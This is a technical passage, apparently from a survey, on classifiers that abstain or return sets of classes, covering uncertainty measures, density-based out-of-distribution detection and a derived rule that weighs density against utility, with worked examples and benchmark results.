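They tested nine rules on Balance Scale, a dataset of 625 examples in three classes, with a parameter γ that controls how much credit a correct but imprecise set gets. At γ = 0.8, a two-class set containing the true class scored 0.82 or 0.84. The rules that score whole sets by utility returned a single class about 70% of the time and averaged 0.902 to 0.904, while the dominance rules returned a single class at least 97% of the time and averaged 0.919. At γ = 0.9, the utility rules did better, averaging about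 0.93 against 0.919 for the dominance rules. The pignistic rule maximises expected utility under its own probabilities, so it could lose to the dominance rules at γ = 0.8 only if those probabilities were inaccurate. They were probably too evenly spread across the classes.

Ma and Denœux also trained the network on 600 artificial examples from three normal distributions and added increasing noise to the test inputs. Average utility fell quickly for every rule, and furthest for the two that nearly always returned a single class. The cautious rules' utility levelled off and sometimes recovered slightly as the noise increased, because larger sets were more likely to contain the true class. This supports returning larger sets for distorted inputs from known classes, but the experiment did not test inputs from new classes, since every noisy input still belonged to one of the original three.

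### Where density is a poor guide

Low density is a good sign of epistemic uncertainty if the classifier has to learn each region from the examples in it, but a model with more structure can apply what it learned in one region to another. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, every straight boundary consistent with the training data puts a particular point in the same class. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some put it in the other class. The data and the density are the same in both cases, so the difference in uncertainty comes entirely from the assumptions about the boundary.

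A structured model can even be most certain where it has no data. Suppose half of n examples lie at x = −1 and half at x = 1, and a straight line is fitted to measurements with noise of variance 1. The variance of the fitted line at x is (1 + x²)/n. This is 2/n at the examples but only 1/n at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. A density gate would abstain at 0, where the line is most reliable. This depends on the true relationship being a straight line, which data at only two values of x can't confirm.

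High density can mislead too, because p(x) depends only on the inputs, not their labels. If a small region of feature space contains 1,000 photographs of birds, two from each of 500 species, the density there is high, but the classifier has only two examples of each species. Adding unlabelled photographs would raise the density further without adding any labels.

Structure doesn't remove the need for a density estimate, however. Suppose that in the running example the builder knows the three classes are normal with standard deviation 1 and estimates each mean from 100 examples. At x = 20, the log odds of C against B are about 90, and errors in the estimated means typically change them by only about 2, so C is almost certainly the most probable of the three classes. But inputs from these classes are so rare near 20 that if new classes produce inputs there, even as a tiny share of all inputs,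 they will outnumber the inputs from known classes.

Low density can indicate that the class probabilities are poorly known or that the input's class may be missing from the list of known classes. If the model is well justified, low density is weaker evidence that the probabilities are poorly known, but it is no weaker as evidence that the class may be missing.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to compare several models that all fit the training data, such as the members of an ensemble or repeated draws from a Bayesian neural network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the usual measure, which is the entropy of the models' averaged class probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual models' probabilities. The first term measures total uncertainty in bits and the second measures aleatoric uncertainty, so the difference is the epistemic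 part.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, instead propose measuring the regret, which is how much worse the classifier is expected to do than an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution. They prove that if abstaining carries a fixed penalty r, measured on the same scale as regret, the best rule is to abstain whenever the regret exceeds r. For a classifier that returns one class, the regret is the average of the models' highest class probabilities minus the highest averaged probability. The same argument works for sets if the loss is 1 − u(y, S). The regret is then the best expected utility under each model, averaged over the models, minus the best expected utility under the averaged probabilities.

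Two models and two classes are enough to compare the measures, again with the 1.6, 0.6 utility:

| P(A) in the two models | Total entropy | Epistemic part | Regret, single class | Regret, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.81 bits | 0.09 bits | 0 | 0.025 |

The averaged probabilities are the same in the first two rows, so only comparing the models distinguishes a known tie from a complete disagreement. In the third row, both models favour A, so a classifier that returns one class loses nothing by not knowing which model is right. A classifier that returns sets has a small regret, because one model would lead it to return {A} and the other {A, B}.

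A rule based on regret also treats noisy inputs differently from one based on total uncertainty. In an example by Franc and Paplham, a predictor estimates a number, the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the variance of the noise is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². A predictor that knows the whole distribution, and abstains when the expected squared error exceeds 1, abstains on more than 99.9% of inputs. It makes predictions around x = −8, where the noise is low but inputs almost never occur. The regret rule accepts noisy inputs as long as the predictor has learned from the training data nearly everything that can be known about them.

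Franc and Paplham tested the regret rule on simulated data in which the true relationship was a cubic curve, averaging over 3,000 trials for each training set size. They measured the average regret on accepted inputs across all acceptance rates. The regret rule did best at every size. With little data it was nearly tied with the rule based on total uncertainty, and its lead grew as data accumulated and noise became the main source of total uncertainty. The test favours the regret rule, since the simulation used the same noise level and prior that the predictor assumed, and the rule is designed to minimise regret. They present the test as a proof of concept and leave real tasks, where the calculation needs heavy approximation, for future work.

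The main weakness of these measures on unknown inputs is that the models can all agree and be wrong. At x = 20, the normal models with slightly different means all predict C, so the regret is nearly zero and the classifier accepts the input. Ensembles of neural networks can fail in the same way. Hein and colleagues showed that each network becomes nearly certain far from the data, so the ensemble disagrees there only if its members predict different classes.

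Many credal sets have the same weakness. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes sets generated by a finite number of models and uses the lowest and highest probabilities those models give as the limits. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) builds its sets from the range of probabilities across plausible models, and notes that researchers disagree on how best to construct such sets. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) starts from a set of plausible likelihoods. All three kinds of set are narrow wherever the models behind them agree, however far the input is from the data. The kernel method of Löhr and colleagues avoids this if the network's features keep unknown inputs away from known ones, because it measures nearby evidence directly.

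### Choosing between the two answers

A builder can base the choice on a sample of low-density inputs from the place where the classifier will work, with labels from experts. Let q be the share of these inputs whose true class is not on the list. The full set is worth (1 − q) g(K) on average. If correctly abstaining on an unknown input is worth 1, ∅ is worth (1 − q)(1 − δ) + q. The full set is therefore better when

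g(K) − (1 − δ) > q / (1 − q)

With three classes, the 1.6, 0.6 utility and δ = 0.7, the left side is 0.467 − 0.3 = 0.167, so the full set is better if fewer than one in seven of these inputs are unknown. If δ is below 0.533, ∅ is better even when every input is known. With a thousand classes, the full set can be better only if abstaining on a known input has a utility below 0.0016. Returning the full set is therefore worth considering mainly when there are few classes, or with utilities such as F5 that give large sets more credit.

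The comparison should also include the set with the highest expected utility. At x = 5, in the gap between B and C, the pair {B, C} may be the most useful answer if new classes are rare and the builder has good reason to trust the assumed shapes of the classes.

Separate signals are worthwhile if the user would act on them differently. For example, a doctor might order tests for three known diseases after one signal and search more widely after the other. The classifier can return ∅ where density is low, and a larger set where density is high but the models disagree or the credal set is wide. But density alone can't distinguish a rare case of a known disease from a new disease, so some patients with a known disease will get ∅. If the doctor would refer patients with either result to the same specialist, one signal is enough.

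## Estimating how densely the training data cover an input

The classifier must first recognise inputs where data are lacking, whether the builder wants it to return ∅ or a larger set for them. In the running example, the formulas for A, B and C give p(x), but with real data the builder must estimate the density from the training examples alone.

### Two estimates by hand

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each training example and adds up the heights of the bumps at x:

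p̂(x) = Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) / (n hᵈ)

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of features, K the shape of the bump (usually a standard normal density), and h the bump's width.

Another estimator uses rₖ(x), the distance from x to its k-th nearest training example. The ball of that radius around x contains k of the n training examples, so dividing k/n by the ball's volume estimates the density at x. With a single feature, the ball is an interval of length 2rₖ(x), so p̂(x) = k / (2n rₖ(x)).

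Suppose the running example has only nine training examples: −1, 0 and 1 from A, 1, 2 and 3 from B, and 7, 8 and 9 from C. Take x = 5 and h = 1. The examples at 3 and 7 are 2 away and contribute 0.054 each. Those at 2 and 8 are 3 away and contribute 0.0044 each, and the rest add almost nothing. The sum is 0.117, and dividing by nine gives 0.013. The third-nearest example is 3 away, so the other estimate is 3/(2 × 9 × 3) = 0.056. The same steps give the rest of the table:

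| Input x | True density | Kernel estimate | Distance to third-nearest example | Density from that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.151 | 0.131 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 3 | 0.056 |
| 9.9 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 2.9 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 7 × 10⁻³³ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 13 | 0.013 |

Both estimates of the density are inaccurate. The kernel estimate is more than four times too high at x = 5 and about 30,000 times too high at x = 20. The nearest-neighbour estimate is only 13 times lower at x = 20 than at x = 1. Yet the kernel estimate ranks all six inputs correctly, and so does the distance, apart from two ties.

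### Why the order is enough

A density gate only checks whether the score is below a threshold, and the builder can set that threshold by rank, for example at the level that 95% of known inputs exceed. If the density is replaced by its logarithm, or by −rₖ(x), the threshold moves with the scores and the gate rejects the same inputs. The scores therefore only have to rank inputs correctly, a weaker requirement than accurate density estimation. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, call it "ordering consistency" and suggest it as a reason why their classifier worked even though density is hard to estimate accurately with many features. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also sets its threshold by rank. It sorts the nearest-neighbour distances of n reference examples and rejects any input whose distance exceeds the one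 at position n(1 − α), where α is the share of known inputs the user is willing to reject.

The order matters most near the threshold. Swapping the ranks of x = 0 and x = 1 does no harm if the gate accepts both, but swapping those of x = 5 and x = 10 can change what the classifier returns. A poor choice of h is enough to cause the second swap. With h = 3, the bumps from B and C spread into the gap between them, and the estimate at x = 5 rises to 0.065, above the 0.037 at x = 10. A rule that weighs density against utility, instead of just applying a cut-off, also depends on the size of the estimates.

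Since only the order of the scores matters, the score need not be a density. For tabular data, a common alternative is an isolation forest. Each tree is built from a random sample of the training examples by cutting the sample at a random value of a random feature, between its smallest and largest values, and repeating this on each part until every example is alone. Inputs in sparse regions tend to be alone after few cuts. If ℓ(x) is the average number of cuts for x and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, the score is 2^(−ℓ(x)/c), with values near 1 for unusual inputs. The trees are small, so scoring an input takes only a few comparisons per tree, whereas kernel and nearest-neighbour methods must store and search the training examples.

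The drawback of this shortcut is that all the cuts fall between training values, so an input beyond the largest value follows the same branches as that value. With the nine examples above, 9.9, 10 and 20 all get the same score as 9.

### Thousands of features

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and both estimators work poorly with that many features. Where the density is smooth, halving the width of a neighbourhood with d features leaves about 1/2ᵈ of the examples in it. With ten features, keeping the same number of examples in the smaller neighbourhood takes about a thousand times as much data, and with 3,072 no dataset is large enough. Distances also become less informative. Two random draws from a standard normal distribution with 3,072 independent features are about 78 apart, give or take 1, so an input's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest.

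Even a perfect density model can mislead about how well the training data cover an input. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite a theorem that nearly all draws from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose features are independent, lie close to a sphere of radius √d around the centre. With 3,072 features, the radius is about 55. The density peaks at the centre, at about 10⁶⁶⁷ times its value on the sphere, but the region around the centre is so small that practically no draw lands there. A density gate would therefore accept an input at the centre more readily than any real draw. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so the problem is less severe for real images, but a similar one appears in practice.

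### Distances between a network's features

Builders of image classifiers usually measure density in the features that the trained network computes just before its class scores, rather than in raw pixels. Hechtlinger and colleagues used 2,048 such features per image from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted a separate kernel estimate to each class. Picking the class with the highest density was correct for 72% of the test images, compared with 79% for the network that supplied the features. The estimates therefore rank the classes well, but this doesn't show that they separate known images from unknown ones. Hechtlinger and colleagues also note that nearest-neighbour distances are faster to compute than kernel estimates.

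Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested nearest-neighbour distances on unknown images. They scaled each feature vector to length 1 and used the distance to the k-th nearest training example as the score, with k = 1,000 for ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, as in most later work, the gate accepted an average of 38% of unknown images for a network trained to place images of the same class close together.

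Without the scaling, it was 61 points higher. Known images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown ones, so two known images can be far apart simply because both vectors are long.

The nearest-neighbour search added about 3 milliseconds per image to the 7 that the network needed. Searching only a random 1% of the training examples added no measurable time and raised the false acceptance rate by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues also tried an isolation forest on the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10. It accepted 65% of unknown images, compared with 11% for the nearest-neighbour distance on the same features. This is only one comparison, but it gives little reason to use isolation forests on image features.

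The main alternative is a Gaussian mixture, which models the features z of each class as a normal distribution with mean μ_y and covariance matrix V_y. The density is the sum over classes:

q(z) = Σ_y P(y) N(z; μ_y, V_y)

The Mahalanobis distance is a simpler version. It uses one covariance matrix V for all classes and looks only at the nearest class:

d(z) = min_y (z − μ_y)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_y)

In the running example V is 1, so d is the squared distance to the nearest mean: 1 at x = 1, 9 at x = 5, 4 at x = 10 and 144 at x = 20. The order matches that of the true density, except that x = 0, where d = 0, ranks above x = 1, where the densities of A and B add up. The builder needs a single pass through the training data and stores only the means and one matrix. Computing the distance can still be slow. Sun and colleagues measured a total of 36 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 10 for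 their own method.

The Mahalanobis distance relies on the assumption that the features are normally distributed within each class, with the same covariance in every class. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the distance on 44 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and found that this assumption often fails badly. In the networks where detection was poor, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than they would under a normal distribution. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they belonged to a known class. Black and single-colour images often produce short vectors, so a gate based on this distance can accept them even though they should be among the easiest to reject.

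Their remedy is again to scale every feature vector to length 1 before estimating the means and the covariance matrix. This lowered the average false acceptance rate over the 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%. The scaling made little or no difference to a few networks whose feature lengths were not a problem to begin with. Müller and Hein also write that nobody has yet made full Gaussian mixtures work on networks of this size without changing the training.

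The evidence is mixed on whether nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distances work better. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distances worked clearly better, and *COMBOOD* (2026) also reports that they were faster and more accurate. But across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 48.9% of unknown images, more than even the unscaled Mahalanobis distance did. The ranking seems to depend on the network, so it makes sense to try both.

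### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

The most direct approach is to train a second network to estimate the density of whole images. A normalising flow is a network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size and can be run backwards. The builder fixes a simple density for z, usually a standard normal one, and the density of the image follows:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

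The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training adjusts f to make the training images as likely as possible. This method takes far more computation than the others, but it gives an exact density under the model and requires no labels.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, this makes a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 image. A gate that rejected the least likely images would therefore have rejected CIFAR-10 images, such as dogs and trucks, and accepted the house numbers.

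The same thing happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the stretching term was the cause, but the problem persisted when they made that term the same for every image. For these restricted flows, they could explain the gap using the pixel means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. House numbers vary less than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so they lie nearer the centre of the distribution, much like points in the high-density centre that random draws almost never reach.

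Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) offer a different explanation in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They show that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is similar in all kinds of images, and learn little about what an image shows. They improved detection by changing the flow's layers to make it rely more on image content.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) gives an explanation closer to the sphere example. The density can be very high along a thin sheet of simple images, but the sheet has so little volume that the model almost never generates an image from it. The proposed test therefore accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's distribution around it extends in many directions. The test matched or beat other methods based on the same generative models. Still,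 *Resultant* (2024) lists several competing explanations and calls the cause unresolved. Using the likelihood of raw images for a density gate is risky unless the builder adds and tests a correction of this kind.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that better models would not solve the problem, because the density itself depends on how the builder chooses to describe the input. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, then

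p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Suppose a new instrument measures the objects in the running example on a scale that compresses the region around x = 5 by a factor of 100. The density there rises from 0.003 to 0.3, so the input in the gap now has the highest density of the six, even though the objects and their class probabilities haven't changed.

A more extreme choice of coordinates replaces x with the share of the training distribution below it. The density is then 1 everywhere, so no density threshold can separate x = 20 from x = 0. The typicality test was meant to fix the problem with the centre of the sphere by accepting only inputs whose log density is close to the average, but here it accepts every input. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works out a case in which a search for rare signals among background events fails in the same way, because the transformed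 background has no low-density regions.

Pixel values are also just one way of describing a scene, so the problem isn't limited to contrived coordinates that nobody would choose in practice. Le Lan and Dinh point out that researchers rarely justify their choice of representation. A density gate needs features that place inputs far apart when the differences between them matter to the user, and no amount of data alone can provide such features. When density scores work well on a network's features, the features themselves are much of the reason.

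Dividing p(x) by a reference density removes the dependence on coordinates because the correction cancels, but the builder then has to choose the reference. One version subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of all the training data from the distance to the nearest class. On Müller and Hein's 44 networks, this version had about the same false acceptance rate as the ordinary distance without scaling (41.8% against 42.5%) and a higher rate with scaling (38.9% against 34.9%).

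### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

A network's features are also a change of coordinates, but usually not an invertible one. Training rewards the network for telling the known classes apart, so it can discard everything else. In the version of the running example with a second measurement z that has the same distribution in every class, a network can ignore z and still classify well. The result is called feature collapse: an object with z = 10 gets the same features as an otherwise identical one with z = 0, so no density estimate on those features can show that it is unusual.

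Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, prevent it by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs, the distance between their features must stay between a lower and an upper multiple of the distance between the inputs:

K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper one stops small changes in the input from producing large changes in the features. Residual connections and spectral normalisation encourage both effects. Residual connections add each layer's result to its input, so that the output is x + g(x). Spectral normalisation divides the weights of g by their largest stretching factor, which limits how far apart g can move two inputs. If g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1, the whole layer multiplies them by at least 1 − c and at most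 1 + c.

After training, Mukhoti and colleagues fit one normal distribution per class to the features and use the total density q(z) to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They keep the softmax for the class probabilities. They prove that the mixture that best fits the density need not give the best class probabilities, which is a good reason to use two separate models.

On CIFAR-10, the density ranked a known image above a house number in 97.9% of pairs, compared with 94.4% for the entropy of the softmax probabilities and 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks. When CIFAR-100 images replaced the house numbers, the figures were 91.3%, 89.4% and 92.1%; the classes in CIFAR-100 are more similar to those in CIFAR-10. The density therefore did about as well as the ensemble with a fifth of the computation.

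The results on ImageNet were much weaker. The unknown images came from ImageNet-O, a set of images selected to fool classifiers. When a known image was paired with an unknown one, the density ranked the known image higher in 59% of pairs with one residual network and 63% with a larger one, compared with 50% for guessing. With VGG-16, an older design without residual connections or spectral normalisation, it did so in 52% of pairs. The network's design clearly matters, but changing it is far from a complete remedy. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from spectral normalisation, since Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections alone already make features sensitive to changes in the input.

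Later work has mostly refined the method. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) extends the constraint to batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step that can stretch distances. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) relies on spectral normalisation to make a simple Gaussian density on the features meaningful, and *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as an obstacle. This work mainly helps people who train their own networks, because those who start from a large pretrained network have to accept the features it already has.

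### New classes that resemble the old ones

Recent benchmarks separate unknown inputs that resemble the known classes from those that are plainly different. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, tested the main scores on ImageNet with three networks. The first two unknown sets in the table, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain new classes of objects similar to the known ones. The others contain plants (iNaturalist), surface textures, and a broad mix of photographs (OpenImage-O). The figures are false acceptance rates in per cent, averaged over the three networks:

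| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 83 | 74 | 52 | 62 | 62 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89 | 76 | 57 | 37 | 57 |
| Mahalanobis | 85 | 74 | 48 | 51 | 56 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 78 | 62 | 22 | 35 | 39 |
| MahaVar | 76 | 59 | 16 | 36 | 37 |

On SSB-hard, the nearest-neighbour and plain Mahalanobis scores did slightly worse than the highest class probability, which contains no information about density. Even the best score accepted three quarters of the SSB-hard images, compared with only one in six of the iNaturalist images.

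MahaVar adds a second term to the scaled Mahalanobis score, the variance of the distances to all the classes. A known image is usually close to one class and about equally far from the others, which gives a high variance. An unknown image tends to be far from all of them, so its variance is lower. Used alone, the variance ranks known images above unknown ones in only 60% of pairings, where chance would give 50%, but it improves the combined score a little. Kim and Yoon tuned the weight of the variance term on a separate part of OpenImage-O. A builder who has no sample of unknown inputs can't tune the weight this way.

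The choice of network matters more than the choice of score. With scaled features, the false acceptance rates in Müller and Hein's study, averaged over the same five sets, ranged from 17.7% for the best network to 52.5% for the worst. On NINCO, a large ConvNeXtV2 network accepted 43% of the images when trained on ImageNet alone and 18% when first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. Part of this improvement may arise because ImageNet-21K probably includes some of the kinds of object that the benchmark counts as unknown. A builder can't expect the same help with a disease or product that didn't exist when the network was trained.

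Müller and Hein note that most of the benchmarks' unknown sets also mistakenly include some images of known classes, which a good score should accept. NINCO has been cleaned of these images, so its results are the most trustworthy of the five.

The ranking of the scores changes again on smaller datasets, so no score is best on every dataset. In Kim and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours did best, ranking a known image above an unknown one in 91.8% of pairs. On CIFAR-100, MahaVar did best with 83.8%, and nearest neighbours reached 78.4%. A density gate can be useful against inputs that are plainly different from the training data, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, it will often accept members of a new class that resembles a known one.

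### Checking a score before using it

A builder can catch many bad scores using only known inputs, but these should be held out from training, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour and the network has already fitted its features to that example. If a threshold meant to accept 95% of known inputs accepts only 85% of the held-out ones, the builder used unrepresentative scores to set it.

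The rejected inputs should also come from many different classes. When Müller and Hein set a gate to reject 5% of the known test images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with the plain Mahalanobis score and from 728 with scaled features. This suggests that the shared covariance matrix fitted more of the classes after scaling.

Some scores assume that features are normally distributed. To check this, the builder can sample feature vectors from the fitted distributions and compare their lengths with those of the real ones. If the real lengths vary much more, this suggests that the assumption is wrong. The same problem appears as heavy tails when the real quantiles are plotted against those of a normal distribution.

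Simple artificial images provide another quick test. Müller and Hein used 17 kinds, such as noise and single colours, and counted a failure if the score accepted more than 10% of the images of a kind. The plain Mahalanobis score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests on three networks, and scaling the features eliminated all the failures. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cites such failures as a reason to use scores that follow the local shape of the data more closely.

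The builder can detect feature collapse by plotting the scores of known and unknown inputs together. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, including many ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as the unknown inputs. With a residual network and spectral normalisation, the two groups had clearly separate densities. With VGG-16 and another older network, the densities overlapped. Clear and ambiguous digits had similar densities, as they should, because ambiguity between classes does not indicate a lack of data.

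The score should also rise as training data are added. If it doesn't, it is probably measuring something other than how densely the data cover an input. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on increasing shares of the digits, the density at the test inputs rose, while the entropy of the class probabilities stayed about the same.

A score can pass these tests and still fail to recognise new classes. With scaled features, a SwinV2 network passed all 17 tests on artificial images, but a network from the same family accepted 62% of the images in SSB-hard. A more demanding test is to train without one of the known classes and see how many of its members the gate accepts. If the density score does no better on this test than the highest class probability, the gate will add little protection against new classes of that kind.

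## Combining density and utility in one decision rule

The simplest way to use a density score is to check it once, before anything else. The classifier abstains if the density is below a threshold t, and otherwise returns the set with the highest expected utility:

```
classify(x):
    if density(x) < t:
        return ∅
    sort the classes by P(y|x), most probable first: y1, y2, ..., yK
    total = 0
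    best_value = 0
    for s = 1 to K:
        total = total + P(ys|x)
        if g(s) * total > best_value:
            best_value = g(s) * total
            best_set = {y1, ..., ys}
    return best_set
```

With t = 0.02, this gate returns {A} at x = 0, {A, B} at x = 1 and {C} at x = 9.9, and abstains at x = 5, 10 and 20.

A builder can add the gate to a classifier someone else has already trained. Hendrickx and colleagues call this sequential learning, as opposed to learning the prediction model and the reject option together. For example, *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, by Van der Plas, Meert and Davis, uses a gate that works with any model. The gate scores each input by its local outlier factor, which compares the density around the input with the density around its nearest neighbours. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also works in two stages. One threshold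 determines which inputs are accepted and another sets the size of the prediction set. The method searches for the pair of thresholds that gives the smallest sets within the user's limits on acceptance and risk.

Two further advantages of the gate are that it only needs a score that ranks inputs correctly and that ∅ always means low density. Its weakness is that it ignores how useful an answer would be. Suppose two inputs both have density 0.03 and are equally likely to come from a new class. If they come from known classes, the first clearly belongs to C, while the second is a tie between two classes. An answer would then be worth 1 for the first and only 0.65 for the second, so the user loses less by abstaining on the second, but the gate accepts both.

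### Deriving a joint rule

A rule that takes this into account follows from Bayes' theorem and a few assumptions about losses. The derivation below doesn't come from a paper, although several published rules have the same form.

Assume that a share π of all inputs are unknown, and that they follow a background density q(x). Known inputs follow p(x), as before. The utilities are:

| | Known input of class y | Unknown input |
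|---|---|---|
| Non-empty set S | u(y, S) | 0 |
| ∅ | 1 − δ | 1 |

The probability that an input at x is unknown is

ρ(x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

A non-empty set is worth something only if the input is known, so its expected utility is 1 − ρ(x) times its expected utility under the class probabilities. That factor is the same for every set. The best non-empty set is therefore the one the classifier would have chosen anyway, and it is now worth (1 − ρ) U*(x). Abstaining is worth (1 − ρ)(1 − δ) + ρ. The classifier should abstain when

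(1 − ρ) U*(x) < (1 − ρ)(1 − δ) + ρ

Dividing by 1 − ρ and rearranging gives

U*(x) − (1 − δ) < ρ/(1 − ρ) = π q(x) / ((1 − π) p(x))

and multiplying by p(x) gives the rule:

abstain when p(x) [U*(x) − (1 − δ)] < λ(x), where λ(x) = π q(x) / (1 − π)

The bracketed term is what the user gains on a known input by getting the best set instead of ∅. When this gain is positive, the classifier returns the best set only if the density is at least λ(x) divided by the gain.

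Since U*(x) is at most 1, the bracket is at most δ. The classifier therefore abstains wherever the density is below λ(x)/δ, however confident the class probabilities are. The input x = 20 needs this protection. Above λ(x)/δ, the density required for acceptance rises as the answer becomes less useful.

If π is 0, then λ is 0 and the classifier abstains when U*(x) < 1 − δ. When predictions are restricted to single classes, this is Chow's rule. If every input had the same U*(x) and the background density were flat, the rule would be a density gate.

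### The six inputs again

Take δ = 0.5, so that abstaining on a known input is worth half as much as a correct single class. Let unknown inputs spread evenly over an interval of length 40, say from −10 to 30, so that q = 1/40, and let π = 0.286. Then λ = 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01. Under the 1.6, 0.6 utility, the results are:

| Input x | p(x) | U*(x) | p(x) [U*(x) − 0.5] | Chance of being unknown | Returned |
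|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.151 | 0.881 | 0.058 | 6% | {A} |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.650 | 0.024 | 6% | {A, B} |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.650 | 0.0004 | 77% | ∅ |
| 9.9 | 0.022 | 1.000 | 0.011 | 31% | {C} |
| 10 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 36% | ∅ |
| 20 | 7 × 10⁻³³ | 1.000 | 4 × 10⁻³³ | about 100% | ∅ |

When an input's class would be certain if the input were known, returning that class requires a density of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which means the chance that the input is unknown must be below a third. Returning both classes in a two-way tie requires a density of 0.01/0.15 = 0.067, which means that chance must be below 13%.

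These are the same six answers that the gate returned with t = 0.02, because none of the inputs is a tie with a density between 0.02 and 0.067. Moving the mean of C from 8 to 6 creates such a tie at x = 4, the midpoint between B and C, where the density is 0.036. The gate returns {B, C} for this input, but the joint rule abstains because 0.036 × 0.15 is only 0.005. The input has a 22% chance of being unknown, so {B, C} is worth 0.51 and ∅ is worth 0.61.

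With the original means, the joint rule accepts about 97% of known inputs. It also accepts about 24% of unknown inputs. These lie among the known inputs, where neither density nor utility distinguishes them from known inputs.

A density estimate that is too high or too low can change what the joint rule returns. With the kernel estimate from the nine training examples, the density at x = 10 is 0.033 instead of 0.018. The product is then 0.017, and the classifier wrongly returns {C}. The nearest-neighbour estimate leads to the same mistake. A gate whose threshold comes from the scores of known inputs would be less affected by such errors, because scores that are too high everywhere also raise the threshold.

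### When ∅ no longer means lack of data

The joint rule has a trap. If U*(x) is below 1 − δ, the bracket is negative, and the classifier abstains at any density.

In the example, this happens when three classes tie. The best set is then all three, worth g(3) = 0.467, while abstaining on a known input is worth 0.5. A million training examples around such an input would not change the result. The classifier also abstains without an exact tie, whenever the top class is below 0.5 and the third is above about 0.23. With class probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, for instance, the best set is the top pair, worth 0.49. No input in the running example comes close to meeting these conditions, but a user who saw ∅ for a three-way tie would conclude that the classifier lacked data, and might collect more for no benefit.

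Since U*(x) is never lower than g(K), the condition that keeps ∅ for lack of data is

1 − δ < g(K)

If g(K) > 1 − δ, the classifier abstains only where p(x) is below λ(x) / (g(K) − (1 − δ)), so a high enough density always produces an answer. With three classes and the 1.6, 0.6 utility, δ has to exceed 0.533. At δ = 0.6 and λ = 0.01, the density required for an answer is 0.15 when three classes tie, 0.04 when two tie and 0.017 when one class is certain. The higher δ also changes the answer at x = 10 from ∅ to {C}, so a builder who raises δ may want to raise λ too.

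The condition is hard to meet when there are many classes, because g(K) is then small. It is easier to meet with a utility that penalizes large sets less. For example, F5 with ten classes gives g(10) = 0.743, so any δ above 0.257 satisfies the condition.

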